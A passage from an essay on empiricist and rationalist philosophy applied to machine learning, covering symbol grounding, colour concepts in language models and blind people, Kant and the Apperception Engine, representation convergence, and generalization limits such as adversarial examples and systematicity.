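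The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had described a related problem in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up any symbol but will find only more symbols. Harnad concluded that some words must get their meaning from our ability to pick out the things they name through the senses, and that definitions can supply the rest. This is close to Locke's distinction between simple and complex ideas. Harnad and colleagues calculated in 2016 that about 1% of a dictionary's words are enough to define all the others, so the words that depend on the senses can be few. In *Language writ large* (2025), he still maintains that language models have no sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they do so well without it partly because of constraints inherent in language at a large scale.

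Harnad's argument shows that definitions alone do not connect words to things, but it doesn't show that this connection has to come before learning how words relate to each other. A model might learn those relations first and later need only a few examples to connect the words to the world.

### Reference without senses

Other philosophers and scientists deny that a model needs senses of its own. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning arises from conceptual role, which is how a mental state relates to other mental states. If so, a model could grasp much of the meaning of "red" from how the word relates to "orange", "colour" and "tomato".

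Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think reference matters but does not require a body or a camera. In 2023 they set two conditions for the lists of numbers inside a model to be about something. The numbers must carry information about something in the world, and a process must have selected them for carrying that information. Numbers learned from text can meet the first condition, because people who had seen tomatoes wrote about them. Training can meet the second when it reinforces answers that people rate as more accurate. Training only to predict text meets it less clearly, since it rewards matching the text even where the text is false. Ratings have a similar weakness, because people sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a true one.

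Text can also be seen as recorded testimony. Most people know about Antarctica only from others, yet they can talk about it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may likewise refer to things because they come from a community whose members dealt with those things. Locke's theory rules this out. He noticed that people give their words "a secret reference" to other people's ideas and to real things, but called this "a perverting the use of words". He was probably wrong about reference, since someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still ask whether a tree is an elm.

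That doesn't answer Hume's question about where ideas come from. He thought reasoning from testimony was indispensable, but he treated it as a source of beliefs, not of simple ideas. A blind person can learn from text that tomatoes are red without having the sensation of red. The remaining issue is how much of the concept of red depends on that sensation.

### Colour and space in text-only models

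*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) suggests a way to make the dispute empirical. If text-only and grounded systems represent a concept the same way, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters. If they differ, data from people can show which system better models the mind.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared text-only models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances reflect how different colours look. They placed 18 common colour words in this space, using the names that people had given to 330 colour samples. They checked whether a model's vectors for the words had similar relations, for example whether violet was closer to purple than to olive. For BERT, a 2018 language model, the best rank correlation on sentences from the web was 0.26, so roughly 63% of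 such comparisons agreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agreement was weak but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

A second test gave much higher scores but is weaker evidence. The researchers fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to positions in CIELAB, and it explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variation than a shuffled control. But they had built each color sample's vector by mixing the vectors of the words people used for it. Samples that look alike get similar mixtures whatever the word vectors contain, so even arbitrary vectors might do well. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 70 to 72 points.

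Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples would let GPT-3 connect such relations to a world. They gave it small grids of zeros containing a single 1, each with the word for the 1's position, such as "north" or "east". They then tested it on words they hadn't taught, such as "south". For colours, they used codes for the amounts of red, green and blue light, teaching mainly shades of red and testing shades of blue.

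GPT-3 might have memorised such codes from the web, so they also rotated some worlds. If "north" meant east, "south" had to mean west. In other worlds, they assigned the direction words at random. The table shows how often the model's first answer was right.

| Words | Normal world | Rotated world | Scrambled world | Guessing among the domain's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
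| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds, so it was using relations between words rather than remembered answers. The rotated colours resemble a case Locke imagined, in which violets give one man the idea that marigolds give another. He thought the two men would use colour words in the same way and never discover the difference. GPT-3's scores were low, even with generous marking that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", and smaller models mostly did no better than guessing. Still, the results are evidence that a system can learn the relations first and connect them to a world later.

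### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind offer a human comparison, because they too learn about colour mainly through language. Locke expected them to learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour. In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a study of 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to name the usual colour of a familiar object, such as yellow for a banana. But the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports that both groups understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. According to Barratt, who described the study for the British Psychological Society, blind people also made similar inferences about new objects.

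Language seems to convey less about how colours resemble each other. For *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to rank pairs of nine colour names by similarity. The rankings of people with any colour vision produced the colour circle. Those of the totally blind all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. Language also seems to convey other colour associations weakly. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

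Locke claimed that a blind person "can never come to know the signification" of the word "scarlet". If knowing what a colour word means includes knowing what has colour, why, and what follows from it, he was wrong. But none of these studies tests whether a blind person has Locke's simple idea of scarlet. An empiricist can give up his claim about meaning and still hold that the sensation itself requires sight.

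### Sensory and motor ratings

Language models also match people better on some parts of a concept than on others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. The ratings covered qualities such as how exciting a word is, how much people experience what it names by smell, and how much they experience it by using their legs. For each model and quality, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings matched individual people's ratings as well as those people's ratings matched each other.

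| Type of quality | Comparisons in which the model did as well |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, which had also trained on images, accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For ratings involving the feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, but it improved most on the qualities most closely related to vision, as one would expect if the images helped.

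A model's ratings may underestimate what it has learned from text. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance.

Ratings can also make models look more human than they are. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what abstract words such as "justice" bring to mind. The models produced more verbal associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. When asked for ratings, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. The models apparently have the information that a concept involves feeling but don't use it as people do. Training on images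 didn't close the gap. That fits Locke's view that some ideas come from reflection, which pictures can't supply, but the gap could also result from how companies train models to answer.

### Features shared across languages and images

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal features of a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages, while other features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in each language. A parrot that had learned to say "small" and "petit", by contrast, would have two unrelated habits. The model's features play part of the role Locke gave to ideas, because words from different languages share them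 and they affect what the model says next. However, they don't have to come from sensation, since text alone could produce them.

In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. That model had trained on images, so the finding doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022) provides better evidence. Jack Merullo and colleagues left a text-only model's weights unchanged and trained a single linear map to turn an image network's output into input for the language model, which could then describe pictures. A linear map can rotate and stretch a set of points but has little power to create new categories, so the two networks must already have organised things in partly similar ways. Training the map still required captioned pictures.

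### Images, robots and the "Era of Experience"

Many current models train on images and sound as well as text. Subotić (2023) argues in *Linguistic Competence and New Empiricism in Philosophy and Science* that the empiricist account of language gets stronger as models and their data become more varied. But changing the format of text doesn't turn it into sensation. GPT-3 read the colour code (255, 0, 0) as text, and an image network receives the same three numbers as the brightness of a pixel. The numbers have different sources. Light from a tomato determines the pixels in a photograph, whereas a description depends on what a person noticed and chose to write.

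Training on robot data adds movement, the area where language models matched people least. In 2023 DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots, with movements coded as tokens. This system, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It had learned from the text and images about many objects that were missing from the robot recordings.

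David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton went further in their 2025 essay on the "Era of Experience". They argue that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data, and that agents will instead learn mostly from the results of their own actions. These agents would have one long stream of experience instead of separate conversations, and would act in the world as well as talk. Their rewards would come from measured consequences. For example, an expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but only someone who eats the cake can discover that an unlikely recipe works.

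Sutton's notion of experience differs from Locke's. Someone who watches the stars without being able to affect them has experience in Locke's sense, though very little in Sutton's. But Locke requires a mind that perceives, while Sutton requires only actions, observations and rewards.

### Rewards from proof checkers and program tests

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean. A program checks whether every step follows. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

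In a common way of learning from such a checker, a model makes several attempts and training adjusts the probability of each in proportion to

reward − average reward

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner. Random text almost never forms a proof, so a system usually has to learn from human proofs before it can learn from a proof checker.

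The checker's verdict resembles Locke's sensation in that it comes from outside the model and the model can't change it by expecting something else. But a reward during training typically changes the weights without being given to the model as input, and Locke thought an idea had to be perceived. An error message that an agent reads and responds to is a better candidate for sensation.

The value of rewards from proof checkers and program tests also depends on the subject. Locke thought that mathematical knowledge came from comparing ideas, and that truths about circles would hold even if no perfect circle existed. On his view, a proof checker could correct someone's reasoning about mathematical ideas but wouldn't be the source of those ideas. A program test is closer to observation, because it shows what a program does. A model that runs a sorting program gets an actual instance of sorting,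 not just a description of it. Even Bender and Koller accepted that tests pairing a program's inputs with its correct outputs could provide partial grounding, if the learner had the means to interpret them. These rewards therefore add most to subjects that text can already present at first hand, such as number, order and the behaviour of programs, and add nothing about sensory qualities such as the taste of a pineapple.

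## Kantian and structural rationalist readings

Locke traced every idea to sensation or to reflection on the mind's own operations. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) thought that Locke, by admitting reflection, had come close to agreeing with him. In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke published only in 1765, Leibniz quoted the maxim that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, and added "except the intellect itself". He argued that the mind finds in itself notions such as being, substance and cause, which the senses cannot provide. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins already mark out the shape of Hercules. A sculptor must still work to uncover the figure, but the block suits Hercules better than any other figure.

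### Kant on synthesis

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that without certain concepts there would be no experience to learn from, only a stream of sensations. Someone looking at a house may see the roof and then the door, and someone watching a boat drift downstream sees it higher up the river and then lower down. In both cases one sensation follows another, but the roof and the door exist at the same time, while the boat changes position. The order of the sensations alone doesn't reveal this difference. Kant thought that the mind has to combine sensations under concepts such as substance and cause before it can experience a house or a moving boat. He called this process synthesis and listed twelve basic concepts, the categories, that govern it.

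An empiricist can answer that people learn the difference by looking around. They can look at the house again from the bottom up, but they can't make the boat's positions appear in reverse. A Kantian will reply that looking at the house again already presupposes a lasting house. The dispute is about whether a learner could discover that things last or has to assume it.

Kant also addressed the problem of the general triangle. He agreed with Berkeley that no image could match the concept, and proposed that it works through a schema, a rule by which the imagination produces images of triangles. Schlicht (2022), in *Minds, Brains, and Deep Learning*, notes that Buckner saw a resemblance between this theory and his own. But Kant's description of the use of schemata as "a hidden art in the depths of the human soul" explains no more than Hume's "magical faculty".

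Leibniz's marble and Kant's categories suggest a position, called structural rationalism here, on which the learner contributes the form of knowledge rather than ready-made ideas. Leibniz and Kant didn't use this label, and the recent authors discussed below don't apply it to themselves. Structural rationalism assumes less than the rationalism Buckner usually has in mind, which relies on an innate theory of the world's basic structure.

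Schlicht finds it hard to place Kant in the modern debate. The categories look nativist because they are prior to experience, but empiricist because they apply to every subject matter. In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) rejects Marcus's reading of Kant as a nativist. On Evans's interpretation, only capacities such as imagination and judgement are built in, and the mind derives the categories by using them. This is very close to Buckner's origin empiricism. The main difference is that Evans's Kant also holds that the form of the result is fixed in advance, since the mind has to interpret its sensations as persisting objects whose properties change according to general laws.

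### How the Apperception Engine works

Richard Evans built this reading of Kant into a program. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, argue that a system can predict its next sensation without having made sense of what it senses. Their Apperception Engine looks for a theory instead:

1. It receives sensor readings as separate facts, such as "sensor a is off at time 2". Some readings may be missing.
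2. It chooses a template that limits how many objects, properties and rules a theory can have.
3. Within those limits, it searches for a theory made of starting facts, rules of change, and constraints on what can be true together. A fact remains true until an incompatible fact replaces it.
4. It runs each theory to produce a complete history, and rejects the theory if the history doesn't include all the readings.
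5. It also rejects theories that lack unity.
6. It keeps the smallest theory that remains, then tries larger templates until time runs out.

Unity has four parts. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects. Conceptual unity requires every property or relation to belong to a constraint that excludes alternatives. For example, an object that is on cannot also be off. Static unity requires the facts at each moment to satisfy all the constraints, and temporal unity requires each moment to follow from the previous one according to the rules.

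The following readings come from two sensors, with question marks for missing values.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

One theory adds an unseen object, c. At each step, b takes a's previous state, c takes b's, and a takes c's. If a and b start on and c starts off, every reading in the table follows. The theory also gives the missing readings and implies that both sensors are on at time 10. Abstraction that only leaves out details could never produce c, because c isn't in the data.

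### What the tests showed

Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, tested the program on several kinds of sequence. These included cellular automata, which were rings of 11 cells that switched on and off depending on their neighbours, as well as drum rhythms and nursery tunes. They also included letter puzzles such as "b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b", in which the letters come in threes and the middle letters run a, b, c, d. The table shows how often each system correctly predicted every reading at the final step.

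| System | Cellular automata (256) | Rhythms and tunes (30) | Letter puzzles (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Engine without conceptual unity | 5.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Engine without spatial unity | 95.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Engine without the preference for small theories | 96.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Simple neural network | 15.5% | 1.3% | 17.9% |
| Recurrent neural network | 3.3% | 0.0% | 18.7% |
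| Guessing that nothing changes | 29.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The engine also solved 17 of 20 tasks that combined light and touch sensors, and 18 of 20 in which moving objects hid one another.

The neural networks did so badly because each could train only on the one short sequence it had to continue. Evans and colleagues consider this the only fair comparison, since the engine saw nothing else either. But the engine started with a language for stating causal rules and some knowledge of each subject, such as the order of the alphabet. The results show how much a built-in form can achieve with almost no data, but not whether a network could learn that form from more experience.

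Removing the unity conditions supports Kant less than the collapse in the second row suggests. In this program, a fact stops being true only when another fact excludes it, and without conceptual unity no fact excludes any other. A sensor that has been both on and off then counts as both forever. A system that stored each sensor's state as one number and overwrote it would not have this problem. Without spatial unity, the engine solved only four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer letter puzzle. Evans and colleagues admit that they had assumed spatial unity was useful "in deference to Kant". They reported no separate results for removing static or temporal unity. The preference for small theories mattered more for rhythms and tunes, and an empiricist can accept that preference as a general bias.

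In 2021 Evans and colleagues removed a major limitation, the need for input already sorted into categories. They added a small neural network that turned raw images into facts, and searched for its weights and the theory's rules together. They still tested the system only on small problems, including the puzzle game Sokoban. Since then, large trained networks have written theories of this kind themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did for the ARC games. If that ability came from training, a learner can acquire the form of such theories without starting from Kant's conditions.

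### Judging machines and hybrid models

*Judging Machines* (Schubbach 2019) applies Kant's account of judgement to ordinary deep networks. For Kant, to judge is to bring something particular under a concept, much as a classifier labels a photograph "dog". A programmer can justify a conventional program's output by pointing to the rule it follows. A network's abilities come from training, so its makers have no predefined rule to point to, and Schubbach concludes that its judgements need a new kind of justification. Kant argued that a rule for applying rules would need another rule to apply it, and that people can practise judgement but not learn it from instructions. Learning to judge from examples therefore fits his theory better than one might expect.

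Kant distinguished judgements that something is possible, actual or necessary. *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective* (2024) argues that softmax, which turns a network's scores into weights, makes every AI judgement one of possibility. This seems hasty, because a weight of 0.99 for "dog" expresses confidence that there is a dog, not just that there could be one. An essay published by e-flux (July 2026) raises a more serious difficulty. Gradient descent can reduce an error without establishing why the error matters, so repeated correction need not amount to reflection in Kant's sense.

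Childers, Hvorecký and Majer argue that networks trained only on data sort things by features that people don't use, and fail to acquire general rules or causal knowledge. They also point out that convolutional networks never arrive at concepts such as negation, "all" and "some". They propose a hybrid architecture, "broadly inspired by Kantian approaches", in which explicit models organise what the network learns. They think that the more a designer builds in, the less the system deserves to be called empiricist, and they count even the number of layers against empiricism.

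By that standard Locke was hardly an empiricist either, since he accepted innate faculties. Their evidence is also out of date, because they wrote in 2021 that skills hardly transferred from one board game to another, and current models can solve games they have never seen. The point about negation is stronger, because no pattern of pixels looks like "not". Locke could answer that the idea comes from reflecting on denying something, but then the mind must already be able to deny things, which is the sort of contribution Leibniz had in mind.

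### Husserl's regress argument

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, offered a more general argument against empiricist abstraction in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). Applied to a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle, it runs as follows:

1. Empiricists hold that the mind forms general ideas by grouping similar things.
2. Things are similar only in some respect. The red triangle resembles the red square in colour and the green triangle in shape.
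3. To form the idea of red, the mind therefore has to group things by colour.
4. If it finds that respect by noticing that some similarities are alike, those similarities must also be alike in some respect, and so on without end.
5. If it doesn't find the respect this way, it already has a general idea that did not come from similarity.
6. Therefore similarity cannot be the source of all general ideas.

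The empiricist can reject the fifth step, because training can fix a respect without the learner having an idea of it. Suppose a network measures the difference between two objects as

d = c × (difference in colour)² + s × (difference in shape)²

Each difference is 0 or 1, and the weights for colour (c) and shape (s) both start at 1, so the red triangle is equally far from the red square and the green triangle. If the network has to predict which fruits are ripe, and ripeness correlates with colour, training will raise c and lower s. At c = 2 and s = 0, the red triangle is at distance 0 from the red square and 2 from the green triangle. The network now groups by colour, although it never had to compare similarities with each other.

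In this example the input already separates colour from shape, but the layers of a deep network can learn such separations from pixels. The learner does need an initial measure of similarity, which Quine accepted as innate, and something that makes colour matter, such as a reward or a prediction task, but neither has to be a concept. However, Husserl also wanted to explain how someone can think of red as a single colour found in many things, count colours, or say that all colours fade. A network that only measures distances can sort red things without having any of these thoughts. Husserl's argument therefore doesn't prove that similarity can't get abstraction started, but it does show that a theory of sorting leaves such thoughts unexplained.

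### Do different networks converge?

If the world determines which similarities matter, learners with different designs should group things alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that they do. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different data and tasks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, because the hypothesis treats pictures and texts as different shadows of the same world.

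Huh and his colleagues compared vision models with language models using about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that the language model represented as most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference between the models' representations.

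Later tests have been mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of one text model into those of another without any matched examples. The results had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true vectors, where 1 means the same direction. This is impressive, but both models had learned from human text. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Also in 2026, Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models fell sharply when they used millions of items instead of a thousand. Some fall is expected because it is much harder to pick the same ten neighbours out of millions. But the remaining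 agreement was mostly about broad categories. For example, two models might both place dogs near other dogs but differ on which dogs are most alike.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, gives a reason to expect agreement on some categories. It holds that a few summary facts carry most of the information that one part of the world provides about distant parts, and that many kinds of learner will therefore discover them. Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a related result. Let X and Y be two halves of a long series of flips of a biased coin, and suppose two learners expect the same patterns of flips:

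- One learner uses a variable L, such as the coin's bias, that makes the halves independent. Once L is known, X says nothing more about Y.
- The other uses a variable M that it can work out from X alone or from Y alone.

M must then be a function of L. Given L, anything computed from X is independent of anything computed from Y. M can be computed from either, so given L it is independent of itself, which is possible only if L determines M. If both variables meet both conditions, each is a function of the other, and the learners have found the same abstraction. With real coins this holds only approximately, because half the flips give only an estimate of the bias. The proof also doesn't show that a learner will use variables of this kind.

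Empiricists can cite convergence as support because networks with different architectures seem to learn the same categories from the data. Structural rationalists can reply that the networks converge because they share a form. Huh and his colleagues' explanation lends some support to both sides. They attribute convergence partly to the world, where few representations work for many tasks at once, and partly to the learners, since deep networks tend toward simple solutions. People chose the pictures and wrote the captions, so the networks may be converging on human categories rather than on reality.

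### What would separate the two views

A moderate empiricist and a structural rationalist both expect a successful learner to end up representing lasting objects and causes. To test between the two views, researchers have to change the world the learner grows up in. Suppose they train a general-purpose network in an artificial world where things regularly vanish and reappear elsewhere. If it learns to expect this as easily as an identical network in an ordinary world learns to expect lasting objects, the idea of a lasting object came from experience. If it keeps expecting objects to last, or learns nothing useful, the form of that idea was fixed in advance. Chicks still expected objects to persist after seeing thousands of them teleport, which supports the rationalist view, at least for chicks.

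Such a test works only if the rationalist names the form beforehand and says how a learner without it would fail. Evans did this when he listed the unity conditions and removed some of them, but his engine could not learn a missing condition from data. An informative experiment would let a learner that starts without the condition try to learn it from about as much experience as a child gets. A strict Kantian might still say that any learner that succeeded had the necessary form all along, and no experiment could refute that.

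## How learned abstractions fare outside the training data

A general idea is useful only if it applies to things the learner hasn't met yet. Hume asked what justifies expecting that it will. In the *Treatise* he argued that all reasoning from experience assumes that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Logic can't prove this assumption, because we can conceive of nature changing, and any argument from past experience is circular, because it already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of custom, without justification.

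Machine learning usually makes this assumption in a precise form, which is that training cases and test cases come independently from the same distribution. Suppose a network is wrong about a share e of all cases in the distribution, and engineers measure a share ê on n test cases that they kept out of training. Then for any margin ε:

P(|ê − e| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 test cases, the chance that a network's measured error is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This holds for any kind of network, but only for new cases from the same distribution as the test cases. On cases from other distributions, a learner depends on its inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

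### Success inside a range

A test case can be new in at least three ways. It can have a new value of a familiar variable, as with a chair turned to an angle that no training picture showed. It can combine familiar parts in a new way, as with a chair covered in tiger fur. Or it can follow a new rule, as in a game with unfamiliar pieces and moves.

A small network shows the difficulty with new values. Suppose it has learned from four points on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and training has produced three rectified units:

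f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

This function passes through all four points. So does the polynomial p(x) = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

| x | x² | Network f | Polynomial p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 5,140 |

Between 0 and 3 the network is never off by more than 0.25, so tests in that range would suggest it had learned to square numbers. Beyond 3 no further units switch on, and its graph continues as a straight line. More training points between 0 and 3 would rule out the polynomial, but they wouldn't show how the curve continues after 3. In 2020 Keyulu Xu and colleagues showed that networks of rectified units generally become linear far from their training data. They also found that networks extrapolate well if designers build the right nonlinear step into the architecture or the input. A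 network given x² as an input, for example, needs only one weight to be right everywhere.

### Objects in unusual poses

Photographs mostly show objects from a limited range of angles. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated 3D models of objects such as school buses and found that a standard convolutional network misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. The network could label an overturned bus a snowplow or a punching bag.

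Larger training sets have helped. In 2022 Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested 38 networks and found that accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points when objects were in unusual poses. For the best network, which had trained on 300 million pictures, the drop was 14.5 points. It made little difference whether a network was convolutional or a transformer. A huge collection probably includes more objects in unusual poses, such as overturned buses, so some of the improvement may come from training on a wider range of cases rather than from generalising better to new ones.

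In 2024 Netta Ollikka and colleagues found that people still identified oddly placed objects more accurately than most networks did, although Google's Gemini 1.5 was also very accurate. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, so they apparently need extra time to recognize such objects. This fits Buckner's view that perception relies on other faculties, perhaps including an imagination that can rotate the object.

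### Texture and shape

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined familiar parts in a new way, with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The table shows how often people and networks chose the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The last result comes from a 2023 study by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues.

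| Viewer | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs repainted in random styles | 81% |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights | 87% |

In 2018, Buckner cited evidence that networks, like children, sort objects by shape rather than colour. Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks, at least those of the time, did not also favour shape over texture.

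Hume's marble globe suggests why, since a viewer needs contrasting examples to tell shape from colour. In ordinary photographs, cats nearly always have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network can classify them by either. The repainted photographs separated the two, as the black globe and the white cube separate colour from shape in Hume's example. The same architecture then learned to rely on shape, so its earlier preference came largely from the data. Children may get such contrasts from toys and drawings, which often have an animal's shape but not its fur.

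A model's preference for shape or texture can also depend on the task. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing only the wording of the prompt could shift a vision-language model's rate of choosing shape from 49% to 72%. The model must therefore have represented both shape and texture.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so little that people couldn't see the difference, and a network became 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon. They used a single step:

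x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Here x is the picture, L is the loss and ε is a small number. The formula makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. These small changes can add up to a large change in the model's output. If a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 10.

Researchers at first tended to blame these errors on quirks that a network had picked up from its training set. But as Buckner noted in 2018, the same altered pictures often fool networks with different architectures and training data. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a possible reason. They altered pictures until a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen category, then labelled each picture with that category. A person might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained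 only on these pictures classified 63% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to predict the categories of unaltered pictures.

Buckner responded in a 2020 article that some of these patterns may be artifacts. He compared them to lens flares, which result from how a camera processes light and aren't part of the scene, but can still show where the sun is. If adversarial patterns are informative in the same way, a network that uses them isn't simply making an error, but scientists would need to distinguish patterns in the world from those created by the network's processing.

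Buckner connected this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and people first examine it before 2100, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2100 or later. Past success therefore can't show which properties a learner should project onto new cases. Buckner's proposal identifies what researchers need to find out, but it doesn't provide a test for artifacts. It also weakens his earlier reply that adversarial examples are irrelevant details, because networks may use the same patterns to classify natural images.

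Training networks on altered pictures makes them more resistant to such alterations. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% accuracy under a standard attack on small photographs. They estimated that people would score about 90%, because some of the altered pictures mislead people too.

### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks can't explain why people combine familiar ideas so easily:

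1. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. Thought is full of such pairs, so a theory of the mind has to explain them.
3. If thoughts are made of symbols, both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and a mind that can build one can build the other.
4. A network can have connections that let it represent one thought but not the other.
5. Therefore a network explains the pattern only if it implements a system of symbols.

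The fourth step shows that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematic thought, though learning might still produce it. A system of symbols doesn't guarantee it either, since its rules could allow "dogs" only before "chase". According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics usually replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn had either underestimated how systematic specialised networks could be or overestimated how systematic people are.

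In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks with an artificial language called SCAN. A network had to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions such as WALK WALK. The networks' success depended on which commands the researchers kept out of training.

| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen commands | 99.8% |
| Commands requiring longer sequences of actions | 20.8% |
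| "Jump" in combination with other words | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned "jump" only by itself but had seen verbs like "walk" in many combinations. A person who understands "jump" and "walk twice" immediately understands "jump twice", but the networks failed to generalize this way. This failure did not show up in their near-perfect score on random commands, because nearly every command in that test closely resembled some in the training data.

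### Practice at combining

In 2023, Lake and Baroni found a remedy by training a small transformer on many short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. Because the meanings changed in every episode, the network couldn't store them in its weights and had to work them out from a few examples.

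After this practice, the network gave the systematic answer on a new language roughly four times in five, about as often as people did. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, but the researchers had included such mistakes in its training. A version trained for SCAN got fewer than 1% of new combinations with "jump" wrong, but it failed on every command in the test with longer sequences.

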